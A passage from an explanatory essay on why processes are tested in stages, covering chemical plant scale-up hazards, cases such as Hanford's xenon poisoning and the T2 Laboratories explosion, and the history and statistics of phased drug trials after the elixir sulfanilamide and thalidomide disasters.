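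The vessel is stable only if a small rise in temperature increases heat removal by more than it increases heat production. Per degree, heat production grows by a fraction *k* = (ln 2)/10, or about 0.069, and heat removal by a fraction 1/Δ*T*, where Δ*T* is the temperature difference between the liquid and the coolant. So 1/Δ*T* must be larger than *k*, which means that Δ*T* must be below about 14.4 degrees. In this example Δ*T* grows in proportion to the vessel's width, so the vessel reaches the limit when it is 14.4 times as wide as the flask, at a volume of about 3,000 litres. A chemist who tried the reaction at 1, 10 and 100 litres would find temperature differences of about 1, 2 and 5 degrees and no runaway. As with the C-141's wing, the small tests would give correct results, but the behaviour changes at a size none of them reached.

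A cooling failure is also more dangerous in a large tank than in a flask, because a flask keeps losing heat to the room while a large tank retains nearly all of it. Suppose the reaction gives off 10 watts per litre and a litre of the liquid needs 2,000 joules to warm by one degree. Without cooling, the temperature would start rising at 18 degrees an hour, then rise faster as the reaction sped up. By the doubling rule, it would run away in about 48 minutes unless the reactants ran out first.

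Engineers can control the heat by putting cooling pipes inside the tank, adding one reactant slowly so that only a little can react at a time, or letting the solvent boil and carry heat off as vapour. Each of these changes the process that the chemist tested, so the firm needs to test it again.

Mixing gets harder with size too. The power a stirrer needs in turbulent liquid is proportional to *N*³*D*⁵, where *N* is its rotation speed and *D* its diameter. To blend the liquid as quickly in the 8,000-litre tank as in the flask, the stirrer would have to turn at the same speed, which would take 3.2 million times the power, or 400 times as much per litre. If the designer instead keeps the power per litre the same, the stirrer turns at about a seventh of the speed and mixing takes about seven times as long. A reactant that enters through a pipe then stays concentrated near the inlet for longer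 and may form by-products there that never appeared in the flask.

### What shows up only in a running plant

Laboratory chemists usually work in batches. They mix the ingredients, wait, and empty the flask. Many factories run continuously and send unreacted material back to the start to avoid waste. Any impurity that neither reacts nor leaves with the product returns with it.

Suppose the fresh feed brings in 0.1 kilograms of such an impurity every hour. In a laboratory batch, that amount might have no noticeable effect. In a plant that drains off 1% of the recycled material each hour, the impurity accumulates until it drains out as fast as it comes in. This happens at 10 kilograms, a hundred times the amount in one hour's feed. If the plant drains off nothing, the impurity keeps accumulating. Even with the drain, it reaches only about a fifth of its final level after a day, so a pilot plant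 that recycles its material can still miss the problem if the engineers switch it off too soon.

The American firm Eastman Chemical met this kind of problem with two processes that had looked simple in the laboratory. According to Attride, in *Rude Awakenings in Pilot Plant Operation*, a continuous process became almost impossible to operate once the engineers closed the recycle loops. In another pilot plant, a batch distillation, which should only have separated liquids by boiling, also turned into a chemical reaction. Attride does not give the cause in the published summary. One common reason for such changes is that a large still takes longer to heat and empty than a small one, which gives slow reactions more time.

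Larcamp lists other faults that take many hours of running to appear. Deposits coat the heat exchangers, residues collect, and the chemicals corrode the metal. Laboratory corrosion tests are often misleading, so Larcamp recommends building the pilot plant from the same metals as the factory and hanging samples of other metals inside it. A pilot plant can also show how much raw material the process wastes. Bench equipment is often too small to show whether a process turns 90% or 95% of its raw material into product, and that difference can decide whether the factory makes a profit.

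Larcamp also wanted engineers to use the laboratory data to predict the pilot plant's performance before running the plant. If the prediction was right, they could trust the same calculation for the factory, and if it was wrong, they had to find out why. Without a prediction, they would learn that the small plant worked but not what would happen in a larger one.

Pressure to get a product to market often defeats this plan. A firm may start designing the factory while the pilot plant is still running. If the experiments then fall behind, the design is finished before the results are in, and Larcamp saw a strong temptation to use the pilot plant only to confirm the design. The firm has in effect decided to go ahead before it has the evidence. Other pilot plants exist mainly to make samples of a new fibre or resin for customers, and their owners may discover too late that nobody collected the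 measurements needed to design a factory.

### From Baekeland to Baton Rouge

Cohen (1996), in *The Early History of Chemical Engineering*, cites research showing that after 1880 British writers began to treat the move from laboratory to plant as a separate activity. Until then most chemists in British industry had done routine analysis. Some people called the new activity chemical engineering.

Leo Baekeland, who advised manufacturers to make their blunders on a small scale, took a similar approach with his own invention, the plastic Bakelite. He discovered it in 1907. According to Linda Hall Library's *Leo Baekeland* (2016), he made the first commercial batches in 1909 in the "Bakelizer", a high-temperature pressure cooker.

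The Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser from hydrogen and nitrogen, shows how a longer run at a larger scale can reveal a fault that a bench test misses. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated the process to the German firm BASF with a bench apparatus that ran for several hours. Carl Bosch and his colleagues at BASF then built larger steel reactors, which burst after about 80 hours. Hot hydrogen under high pressure had entered the steel and removed the carbon that made it strong. Haber's demonstration had shown that the chemistry worked, but it was far too short to reveal this damage. Bosch lined the reactors with soft iron, which has little carbon to lose, and drilled small holes in the outer steel shell so that hydrogen leaking through the lining could escape. BASF opened a full-size factory at Oppau in 1913.

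Oil companies later made pilot plants a routine part of research. Invention & Technology's *America's High-Tech Triumph* traces this to 1927, when Standard Oil of New Jersey began recruiting staff and graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a research centre in Baton Rouge, Louisiana. The centre could build and support pilot plants of any size a project needed. One of the processes it introduced was fluid catalytic cracking, which became a major source of raw materials for the chemical industry.

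### The poison that Oak Ridge missed

During the Second World War, the chemical firm DuPont built reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium for atomic bombs. The X-10 Graphite Reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, came before them, starting up on 4 November 1943. Its designers planned for 1,000 kilowatts. According to Voices of the Manhattan Project's *B Reactor*, the first Hanford reactor was meant to produce 250,000 kilowatts.

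X-10 was a pilot plant for only some parts of Hanford. When DuPont planned to cool the Hanford reactors with helium, the smaller, air-cooled X-10 was a reasonable model. Then DuPont switched to water. Dale Babcock, who ran physics in DuPont's technical division, explains in the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock's and Samuel McNeight's Interview (1965)* that this left Hanford without a true pilot reactor. X-10 still proved that a reactor could run continuously at full power, gave engineers practice in sealing uranium in aluminium, and supplied plutonium to a pilot version of Hanford's chemical separation plant.

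DuPont tested the water cooling separately, on the bank of the Columbia River. Engineers pumped treated river water past tubes that stood in for the uranium fuel and were heated with steam from five old locomotives. The water looked clear, but within about a day a jelly-like film had grown on the tubes and almost stopped the flow. DuPont changed the water treatment and the film disappeared. The rig contained no uranium and represented only two or three of the reactor's channels, but it had the right water, metal and temperature, which caused the film.

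The fault that nearly stopped Hanford was in the nuclear reaction itself. A reactor keeps running only if each fission, the splitting of a uranium atom, leaves on average one neutron to cause another. Anything that absorbs neutrons without splitting reduces the supply, and Hanford had very few neutrons to spare. One product of fission is iodine-135, which decays over several hours into xenon-135. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons extremely well. Its tendency to do so turned out to be about 3.5 million barns, when the highest value physicists then knew of was about 50,000.

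The amount of xenon in a reactor depends on the neutron flux, φ, which is the number of neutrons crossing each square centimetre every second. Fission produces xenon in proportion to φ. Xenon disappears in two ways, by decaying at a fixed rate and by capturing neutrons at a rate proportional to φ. Once production and removal balance, the fraction of neutrons lost to xenon is

loss = *M* × φ / (φ + φ₀)

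where *M* is the largest possible loss and φ₀ is the flux at which capture removes xenon as fast as decay does. Dividing the decay rate, about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ per second, by the absorbing area of a xenon nucleus, 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ square centimetres, gives a φ₀ of about 6 × 10¹² neutrons per square centimetre per second. Well below that flux, the loss is small and grows roughly in proportion to power.

The usual explanation for the failure at Oak Ridge is that X-10's flux was too low to reveal the xenon. Bankoff, who took part in the project, gives this account in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (2004), but figures in Snell and Weinberg's *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge Graphite Reactor* contradict it. At 500 kilowatts, xenon absorbed about 0.025% of X-10's neutrons, enough to observe. To compensate, the operators would have had to move the control rods, which absorb neutrons, about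 15 inches over 20 hours. But they already pulled the rods out routinely as the reactor warmed up, because heat also slowed the reaction, and that adjustment hid the xenon effect. Once the physicists knew what to look for, they saw it "very clearly". They had missed it because low power made the signal weak and they had no reason to look for it.

John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, worried that some unknown fission product might absorb neutrons, and calculated that it would be dangerous if its absorption cross-section exceeded about 150,000 barns. In the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock recalls going to Oak Ridge with Wheeler to look for signs of one when the X-10 reactor started up or shut down. The operators had not calibrated their instruments for that measurement, so the visit produced no usable data. Babcock believed he had the authority to insist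 on a proper test but chose to stay on good terms with the operators, and decades later he still didn't know whether that had been the right decision.

The first Hanford reactor started its chain reaction on 26 September 1944, according to the National Park Service's *Hanford*. It shut down on its own the next day, later restarted, and then lost power again. Wheeler inferred from the timing that a fission product was decaying into a strong neutron absorber, and he identified three possible pairs of substances. Three teams calculated how each pair would behave, and iodine and xenon fitted the measurements. The reactor had restarted as the xenon decayed.

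DuPont could overcome the xenon by loading more uranium because it had built 2,004 fuel channels, while the physicists had calculated that the reactor needed about 1,500. According to Bankoff, the power levelled out with about 1,950 channels in use. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that some scientists had complained that DuPont was too cautious, and that the first irradiated fuel came out on Christmas Day.

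Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Bankoff names Hood Worthington, the head of design, and says that a one-third margin was normal in chemical engineering. Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure* names the engineer George Graves, while a retelling in the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* says that the technical director, Crawford Greenewalt, pressed the army for more than 1,500 channels. Babcock remembers arguing for the extra channels himself because small design changes kept using up spare neutrons. He did so just before the blocks of the radiation shield were due to leave the factory, and the change delayed the work by about a week. *Calculation of xenon in a Hanford pile*, a technical report from the site, adds that the designers had allowed for an unknown strong absorber. Whatever the reasons for the margin, it could help without anyone predicting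 xenon-135 in particular. Babcock thought that without the extra channels the reactor would have made perhaps 100 grams of plutonium a day instead of 250, while Bankoff thought it might not have worked at all.

### T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories was a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a petrol additive called MCMT. Its owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had never worked with reactive processes before. This account comes from *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

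In 2000 and 2001 the chemist made about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor, working from old patents. T2 then went straight to a second-hand tank of 2,450 gallons, or about 9,300 litres. If the two vessels had the same shape, each square metre of the tank's wall would have had to remove about 21 times as much heat as the same area of the glass reactor's wall. The glass reactor had sometimes needed heating but never cooling, so it gave no useful guide to how much cooling the tank would need.

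In the first step of the process, molten sodium reacted with an organic compound in a solvent, giving off hydrogen and heat. The margin between normal operation and disaster was narrow:

| Temperature | Event |
|---|---|
| 99°C | The sodium has melted and the operator starts the stirrer |
| 149°C | The operator turns off the heating, but the reaction keeps warming the tank |
| 182°C | The operator starts the cooling |
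| 193°C | The highest temperature in the chemist's laboratory tests |
| 199°C | The sodium begins to react with the solvent, releasing far more energy |

The laboratory tests had stopped about 6 degrees short of the second reaction, and the owners probably never knew it existed. When the board's investigators heated the same mixture in a sealed test cell, the second reaction raised the temperature at 1,300 degrees a minute and burst the cell.

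The investigators found the fault with a laboratory test. A pilot plant would have shown T2 that the first step needed cooling, at a scale where a mistake would do less harm. But its operators would not have seen the second reaction either if they had always followed the normal procedure and the cooling had never failed. Someone had to ask what would happen without cooling and then test it. One of T2's design consultants had recommended a hazard and operability study, in which a team asks what would happen if each part of the process went wrong. The board found no sign that T2 did one.

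T2's early production runs were in effect an unplanned full-scale pilot stage, and several showed signs of danger. The first batch, in January 2004, produced unexpected heat, and T2 added cooling to the first step. The fifth had a runaway reaction but did not explode, and the tenth also became hotter than expected. T2 changed the recipe after each batch instead of repeating a batch to find the cause. After the eleventh, the owner who was an engineer told investors that full-scale production had succeeded. In July 2005 T2 increased the batch size by a third, and the board found no record of any further analysis. T2 had evidence at each of these points, but no one independent was required to judge it before production continued.

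On 19 December 2007, during batch 175, the operator had someone call the owners to report a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the tank burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT, throwing debris up to a mile away. The explosion killed four people, including one of the owners, and injured 32, most of them workers at neighbouring businesses.

The board could not tell which part of the cooling system had failed. Any one of several faults, such as a stuck valve or a blocked pipe, could have stopped the cooling, and T2 ran parts until they broke. The last protection was a disc designed to burst and release the pressure at about 27 atmospheres. T2 had sized it for the hydrogen from a normal batch. Once the second reaction was under way, a disc set to that pressure probably could not have saved the tank, whatever its size. A disc set to burst at about 5 atmospheres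 would probably have worked, because the liquid would have boiled off during the first reaction and taken the heat with it.

A long run of completed batches was weak evidence of safety. If the cooling had a 1 in 200 chance of failing badly in any one batch, the chance of getting through 174 batches without such a failure would still be about 42%. Accidents like T2's had also happened before. In an earlier study, the board had counted 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001, which killed 108 people. Runaway reactions caused 35% of the accidents.

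### What RAND found in 44 plants

Single cases can't show how often new plants disappoint their owners. The oil crises of the 1970s made that question urgent for the US government, which wanted to know what fuel from coal and shale would cost. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979) began the work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It covered ten projects for new kinds of energy plant, and the cost estimates for all ten had risen sharply. Companies had built four of the plants, and three of those performed poorly.

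Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) followed with a larger sample in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*. Thirty-four companies gave them confidential data on 44 plants built in North America over about fifteen years. Most of the plants were the first of their kind, but a few were standard. The researchers measured cost errors by dividing the estimate made at each stage of a project by the final cost, so a $50 million estimate for a plant that cost $100 million would score 0.5. They measured performance by comparing actual production with the company's plan, especially in the second six months after start-up, when a plant should have got past its first troubles.

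More than half of the plants missed their production goals in those six months. Companies also often underestimated costs. Merrow and colleagues found that three things explained most of the variation in cost errors: how much the technology differed from that of earlier plants, how little the company had settled about the site and the project when it made the estimate, and how complex the plant was. Inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather, which companies often blamed, were not the main causes.

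New technology also explained much of the variation in performance. The other important factor was whether the plant handled solids. Powders and lumps flow less predictably through pipes than liquids and gases do, and they can clog equipment and wear it out in ways that are hard to calculate from a small sample.

Companies could have known most of these things long before they spent much on detailed engineering. A manager at a gate could therefore discount a confident estimate for a new and complicated plant that the engineers had barely defined. The results don't directly measure the value of a pilot plant, because the main factors describe the technology and the project, not the earlier tests. With only 44 plants, all from companies willing to share their records, the exact size of each effect is also uncertain. But the pattern makes sense, since the more a plant differs from earlier ones,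 the less its designers can draw on experience and the more they depend on tests and calculations.

### When a good model can replace the pilot plant

Larcamp did not think every process needed a pilot plant. When chemists knew how a reaction worked and how fast it went, as they did for many slow reactions in a single liquid, engineers could often design the factory from calculations and fix minor mechanical problems during start-up. Reactions involving solid catalysts, several phases or the formation of long-chain molecules were much harder to calculate. Some processes were so complicated that the research needed to design a good pilot plant would cost more than a factory, and Larcamp thought it could be cheaper to gamble on building the factory without one.

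A test is worth running when *p* × *d* × (*L* − *l*) > *c*. Suppose a pilot plant costs $10 million (*c*), including the cost of the delay, and reveals 70% of serious faults (*d*). A fault costs $40 million to fix in the factory (*L*) and $2 million in the pilot plant (*l*). The pilot plant then pays for itself if the chance of a serious fault (*p*) is above about 38%. For a familiar reaction with a 5% chance of a fault, it would save only about $1.3 million on average, so the firm should skip it. Many of the plants in the RAND study were probably risky enough to justify a pilot plant, although one would not have prevented every shortfall. The calculation leaves out injuries and deaths, and preventing them can justify a test that loses money.

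Better models lower the chance of a fault, and models have improved a great deal since Larcamp's time. Powell, then Shell's chief scientist for chemical engineering, reviewed the changes in *Petrochemical Pilot Plants* in 2008. Before about 1960, engineers often ran large distillations just to find out what a mixture contained. By 2008 they could analyse a sample of less than a millilitre, and software could predict many separations without an experiment. Engineers increasingly used the pilot plant to calibrate a computer model, then used the model to explore conditions they had never run, so they needed fewer pilot runs.

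Powell notes that these advances could let companies build smaller pilot plants or skip the stage altogether. Companies still often built them at the same scales as earlier generations had, partly because strong competition had cut profit margins and made them less willing to take risks. They also kept to sizes that had exposed surprises in the past, because a pilot plant is partly meant to reveal what nobody anticipated, and a model contains only the effects its builders included. A model of T2's process that included only the intended reaction would have predicted that the tank was safe at 199°C.

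This is a cautious habit more than a proven rule. Powell doesn't count the surprises that pilot plants caught, or the projects that succeeded without one. The argument is strongest for a process with new chemistry, solids or closed recycle loops, and much weaker for the fifth plant of a familiar type, because the first four have already tested the model at full size.

A company can also avoid scaling up by copying a plant that already works. In the mid-1950s, according to Invention & Technology, a German chemical company quadrupled its output of one product by building three more production lines exactly like the first. This ruled out unexpected problems from scaling up, but it cost more than building one large line. By a common rule of thumb, the cost of a plant rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6, so a single line four times as large would have cost about 2.3 times as much as the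 original, while four identical lines cost four times as much.

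## How drug trials came to be divided into phases

Chemical firms usually decide for themselves whether to build a pilot plant. Until 1938, American drug firms could likewise decide whether to test their drugs. A 1906 federal law punished false labels, but it did not require anyone to show that a medicine was safe before selling it. Today a new drug must normally pass through three phases of human trials, and most of the rules for these trials date from two disasters.

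### The elixir and the law of 1938

Doctors had safely used sulfanilamide tablets and powder against streptococcal infections for some time. According to Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, a Massengill salesman reported in June 1937 that customers in the southern states wanted the drug as a liquid. The firm's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. Massengill sent 633 shipments around the country, starting in early September. A few simple animal tests would have shown that the mixture was deadly. So would a search of the medical journals, which had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys.

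Many of the victims were children with sore throats. The first reports of deaths reached the American Medical Association on 11 October, and the FDA put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work finding the remaining bottles. They recovered just over 234 of the 240 gallons Massengill had made. The other six gallons or so killed 105 people and put more than 300 in hospital, according to *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, from the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that they contained alcohol. If Massengill had called its product a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to act.

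The 1938 law gave the FDA 60 days, which it could extend to 180, to object to a firm's safety evidence before a drug could be sold. But the law did not require animal tests before human ones, and the agency did not use its power to regulate trials until 1961. Firms could therefore give a new drug to its first patients without FDA review.

The evidence that reached the FDA was often poor. Junod quotes William Goodrich, the agency's former chief counsel, on how firms collected it. A company physician would leave samples with a local doctor, who wrote back that he had tried the drug on eight patients and "they all got along fine". Better methods existed by 1948, when the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill and his colleagues published a trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis. They had too little of the drug for everyone, so they chose at random who would get it and compared those patients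 with the rest. In 1951, one expert estimated that 45% of clinical trials still had no comparison group.

### Thalidomide's American patients

By the late 1950s firms were selling the sedative thalidomide in 46 countries, and some doctors recommended it for morning sickness. It caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. In 1960 the firm Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA physician who reviewed the application, asked for more evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Under the 1938 law, the firm could sell the drug unless she kept objecting.

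Thalidomide reached American patients even though Kelsey kept it off the market. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* records that Merrell had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 people. The firm called this a clinical trial, but the doctors did not tell their patients that the drug was experimental, and some doctors were confused about its status themselves. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported having babies with deformities.

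This "trial" exposed more people than most full-scale trials do today, but almost nobody learned anything from it. No law required the doctors to record who had taken the tablets or to check on them afterwards. The evidence against thalidomide came from a paediatrician in Germany and an obstetrician in Australia, who noticed the injured babies in 1961.

The warning then spread slowly. The German manufacturer told Merrell in late November 1961 that it was withdrawing the drug. According to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, Merrell wrote only to the 37 doctors listed in its application. Most Americans heard about the danger in July 1962, when allies of Senator Estes Kefauver leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*. Kefauver had been trying for years to pass a drug bill, which Congress now passed almost unanimously.

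### What the new rules demanded

Several of the new requirements addressed things that Merrell or its doctors had done. Researchers had to tell people that a drug was experimental and get their consent, a provision that Senator Jacob Javits sponsored. They also had to supervise the trial personally, keep records of the people who received the drug, and promise not to pass it on to other doctors.

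Before the first human trial, the sponsor, usually the drug firm, now had to send the FDA an investigational new drug application, or IND. It had to include toxicity test results, how the firm made the drug, and a plan for the trial. The 1963 regulations that set up this system also defined the phases.

Proof that a drug worked now had to come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. Congress applied this standard to old drugs too. From 1966, thirty expert panels reviewed the medicines that had reached the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Dozens of manufacturers asked for hearings to save drugs that the FDA wanted to withdraw, but by the end of 1971 the agency had not found enough evidence in any of these cases to justify one. The FDA was applying its own rules, which leaves some room for doubt, but the courts upheld those rules.

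In Britain, the drug industry's association issued guidelines for phase one trials in 1970, but the law did not regulate these trials until May 2004, according to *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022*.

### The three phases in current law

The definitions now in force are in eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations.

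| | Phase one | Phase two | Phase three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Learn what the body does to the drug, what the drug does to the body, and which side effects appear as the dose rises | Find out whether the drug works against a particular disease, and learn its common short-term side effects | Weigh benefits against risks, and gather what doctors need to know to prescribe it |
| Usual size | 20 to 80 healthy volunteers or patients | Up to several hundred patients | Several hundred to several thousand patients |
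| Needed before the next step | Enough knowledge of the drug's behaviour in people to design a sound phase two trial | Preliminary evidence that the drug works | Substantial evidence that it works, and that it is safe enough for its purpose |

The regulation describes this as a general pattern, and the phases may overlap. A cancer drug, for instance, may show early signs of working while doctors are still raising the dose.

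The FDA looks for different faults at different stages. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987) limited the agency's power to halt a phase one trial to cases of unreasonable and significant risk to the people in it. In phases two and three, the agency could also halt a trial whose design was too poor to produce valid evidence. This makes sense because a poorly designed trial in 30 people wastes little and researchers can change the plan as they learn, while one in 3,000 people exposes all of them to risk without producing useful results.

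Whether the FDA must give its approval also depends on the stage. A first human trial may begin once the sponsor has filed its IND and 30 days have passed without an objection from the FDA, but a drug can't be sold until the agency explicitly approves it. The requirement is therefore weaker for a trial on a few dozen closely watched people than for sale to the whole market.

### What a trial of a given size can reveal

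If a drug harms a fraction *r* of the people who take it, the chance that all *n* people in a trial escape harm is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one case is therefore 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| How often the drug does the harm | Chance of a case among 80 people | Among 300 | Among 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 55% | 95% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 26% | 95% |
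| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 3% | 26% |

Even after phase three, a harm that strikes one person in 10,000 will probably stay hidden until the drug is on sale.

Often a trial ends with no case of some feared harm, and the developer wants to know how common that harm could still be. The usual answer is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is very close to −*r*, so *r* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 80 people without a case, a rate of up to 3/80, or about 1 in 27, is plausible. After 3,000 people without a case, the limit is 1 in 1,000. If a million patients then take the drug, up to 1,000 injuries would be consistent with the trial's result, though the true number may well be zero.

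These figures overstate the chance of detecting a rare harm when some participants don't take the drug. In a phase three trial of 3,000 people, half may receive a placebo, a dummy treatment. With only 1,500 people taking the drug, the chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 harm falls from 95% to 78%.

Researchers must also recognise that the drug caused the harm. Suppose a trial has 1,500 patients in each group, 1% of patients would have a heart attack during the trial anyway, and the drug causes one more in every 1,000 people. The researchers should expect 15 heart attacks in the placebo group and 16 or 17 in the drug group. Two such counts often differ by five or six by chance, so the researchers would have no reason to suspect the drug.

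The rule of three also applies only to people like those in the trial. The 17 injured babies amount to about one for every 1,200 of Merrell's patients, which looks like a rare harm, but among the 207 pregnant patients the rate was about one in 12. These figures are rough, since nobody followed the patients properly and some babies have deformities for other reasons. At a rate of one in 12, a trial would have needed about 35 pregnant women for a 95% chance of at least one case, and a trial of men would have produced none, however large it was. Deliberately giving 35 pregnant women an untested sedative would have been indefensible. Helen Taussig, the American heart specialist who investigated the German cases in early 1962, called instead for tests on pregnant animals.

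### Where candidates fail, and what early failure saves

In *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, Chancellor (2024) calculated how often drugs passed each stage between 2014 and 2023, using 10,954 development programmes from the industry database Biomedtracker, each for one drug aimed at one disease. The table below applies those rates to 1,000 programmes. The costs per trial phase are invented round figures, because real costs vary widely. According to *D3 Receptor-Targeted Cariprazine*, a full set of clinical trials for one new drug can cost from $161 million to $4.54 billion in 2019 dollars.

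| | Phase one | Phase two | Phase three | FDA review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 47.3% | 28.0% | 55.0% | 91.8% |
| Programmes entering | 1,000 | 473 | 132 | 73 |
| Programmes that stop here | 527 | 341 | 60 | 6 |
| Assumed cost of each | $25 million | $60 million | $250 million | not counted |
| Total cost | $25 billion | $28 billion | $33 billion | not counted |

About 67 of the 1,000 programmes end in approval. All 1,000 together cost about $86 billion, or $1.3 billion for each approved drug, and roughly three-quarters of the total is spent on programmes that fail. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026 review, similarly puts the cost of a new drug at $1 billion to $2 billion or more and the share spent on failures at about 75%.

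Most programmes stop in the first two phases, before the most expensive trials. If firms sent all 1,000 straight into phase three, they would spend $250 billion to find the same 67 drugs. With 50, 300 and 3,000 people per drug in the three phases, the staged approach involves about 590,000 people. Going straight to phase three would involve 3 million, most of them in trials of drugs that would never reach the market.

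Catching failures earlier would save more. If phase two could pick out half of the 60 programmes that now fail in phase three, firms would save about $7 billion. But a stricter phase two may also reject good drugs. If it stopped one in ten of the programmes that would have succeeded, the cost per approved drug would fall only from $1.29 billion to $1.28 billion, so almost all of the gain would disappear. Patients would also lose about seven useful drugs.

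Firms have become stricter in early trials. Chancellor found that the phase one success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. Phase one used to be mainly a safety check on healthy volunteers. Firms now often enrol patients, look for early signs that the drug works, and drop it if they see none. Phase three success fell too, which Chancellor found worrying, since it should have risen if firms were selecting better candidates. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs clinical trials, reports that success rates are now holding steady, so the overall decline seems to have stopped.

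These percentages don't measure how often trials detect unsafe or ineffective drugs. A firm may abandon a safe, effective drug because a rival reached the market first, and Chancellor names poor market prospects as a leading reason for stopping. The chance of success also differs by disease, from 19.1% for blood disorders to 4.5% for respiratory ones. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, warned that estimates from databases curated by the industry may suffer from selection bias. Their own results, from more than 21,000 compounds, differed from earlier ones in several cases.

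### The dispute over delay

Critics of the 1962 law argued that it would keep useful drugs from patients and raise prices. Some also thought that patients should decide whether a safe drug was worth trying. The critics could point to a fall in FDA approvals, from an average of 46.2 new single drugs a year before the law to 15.7 a year in the following decade, according to Tantibanchachai.

That count doesn't show how many of the missing drugs would have helped anyone. Experts had told Kefauver's hearings that most new products were no better than old ones, and the review of older medicines found little evidence for many of them. Some of the fall was therefore what Congress intended. But higher testing costs also discourage firms from developing good drugs, especially for small markets, and the count can't separate the two effects.

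In 2025, drugs took a median of 10 years to go from first human trials to approval, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials had grown by three months. Nobody learns anything from patients during these gaps, so this part of the delay adds little safety.

The FDA's leaders now argue for faster early trials. In FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, who heads the agency's centre for biological medicines, wrote that phase one trials may take up to two years in the United States but nine months in China. This compares an upper limit with what seems to be a typical figure, so it probably exaggerates the difference. Mikhail also blames much of the delay on things other than the required evidence. He says firms submit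 more data than they need because they fear a halt, then wait for ethics boards, hospital contracts and volunteers. In September the FDA (2026) opened a pilot programme to shorten preparation for trials. Research institutions will help firms write their applications, and the agency will review each part as it arrives. If Mikhail is right about the causes, the programme could save months without weakening the agency's review.

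The best evidence for keeping the later phases is how often drugs fail in phase three. Drugs enter it with encouraging results from phase two, yet 45% of programmes do not advance beyond it. If the FDA approved drugs after phase two, many of the drugs that now fail would be on sale, and firms would have less reason to run the trials that expose those failures.

Whether phase three is worth the wait depends on the disease. Suppose it takes three years, 55% of the drugs entering it would each save 1,000 lives a year, and the other 45% would kill people. Waiting would then mean an average of 1,650 avoidable deaths per drug (55% of 3,000). Selling the drugs at once would do more harm than waiting only if each bad drug killed more than about 1,200 people a year. For a fatal illness with no other treatment, that might be a strong argument for early access. For a sleeping pill like thalidomide,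 which saves no lives, even a small risk of death or deformity justifies the wait. The calculation also assumes that doctors would spot the bad drugs after three years on sale, and Merrell's 1,200 doctors did not spot the harm thalidomide caused.

The latest argument is about how many large trials a firm must run. The FDA's 1970 rules for older drugs called for positive results from at least two studies, and two became the usual standard for new drugs. Since 1997 the agency has also been allowed to accept one trial with supporting evidence. In February 2026 two of its leaders, Prasad and Makary, made this approach the default. They wrote in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that the supporting evidence could include laboratory findings about how the drug works or data from a related disease.

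Arithmetic gives them some support. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach phase three and half of them work. A drug that works has a 90% chance of passing each trial, and a useless one has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the FDA required one successful trial, it would approve 450 useful drugs and 12 or 13 useless ones. If it required two and firms gave up after any failure, it would approve 405 useful drugs and almost no useless ones. The extra trial would keep out about a dozen useless drugs, but also 45 useful ones.

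A trial can mislead because of its design or the patients it enrolled, as well as by chance, and a separate trial can expose that. A second trial of the same size also doubles the number of people in whom a rare harm could appear. If 1,500 people take the drug without a case, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 500, by the rule of three. With 3,000 people, that limit falls to 1 in 1,000. If a million people then took the drug, the number injured could plausibly be up to 2,000 in the first case and up to 1,000 in the second. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports a similar concern that, for diabetes and high cholesterol, even one large trial may not reveal all the risks.

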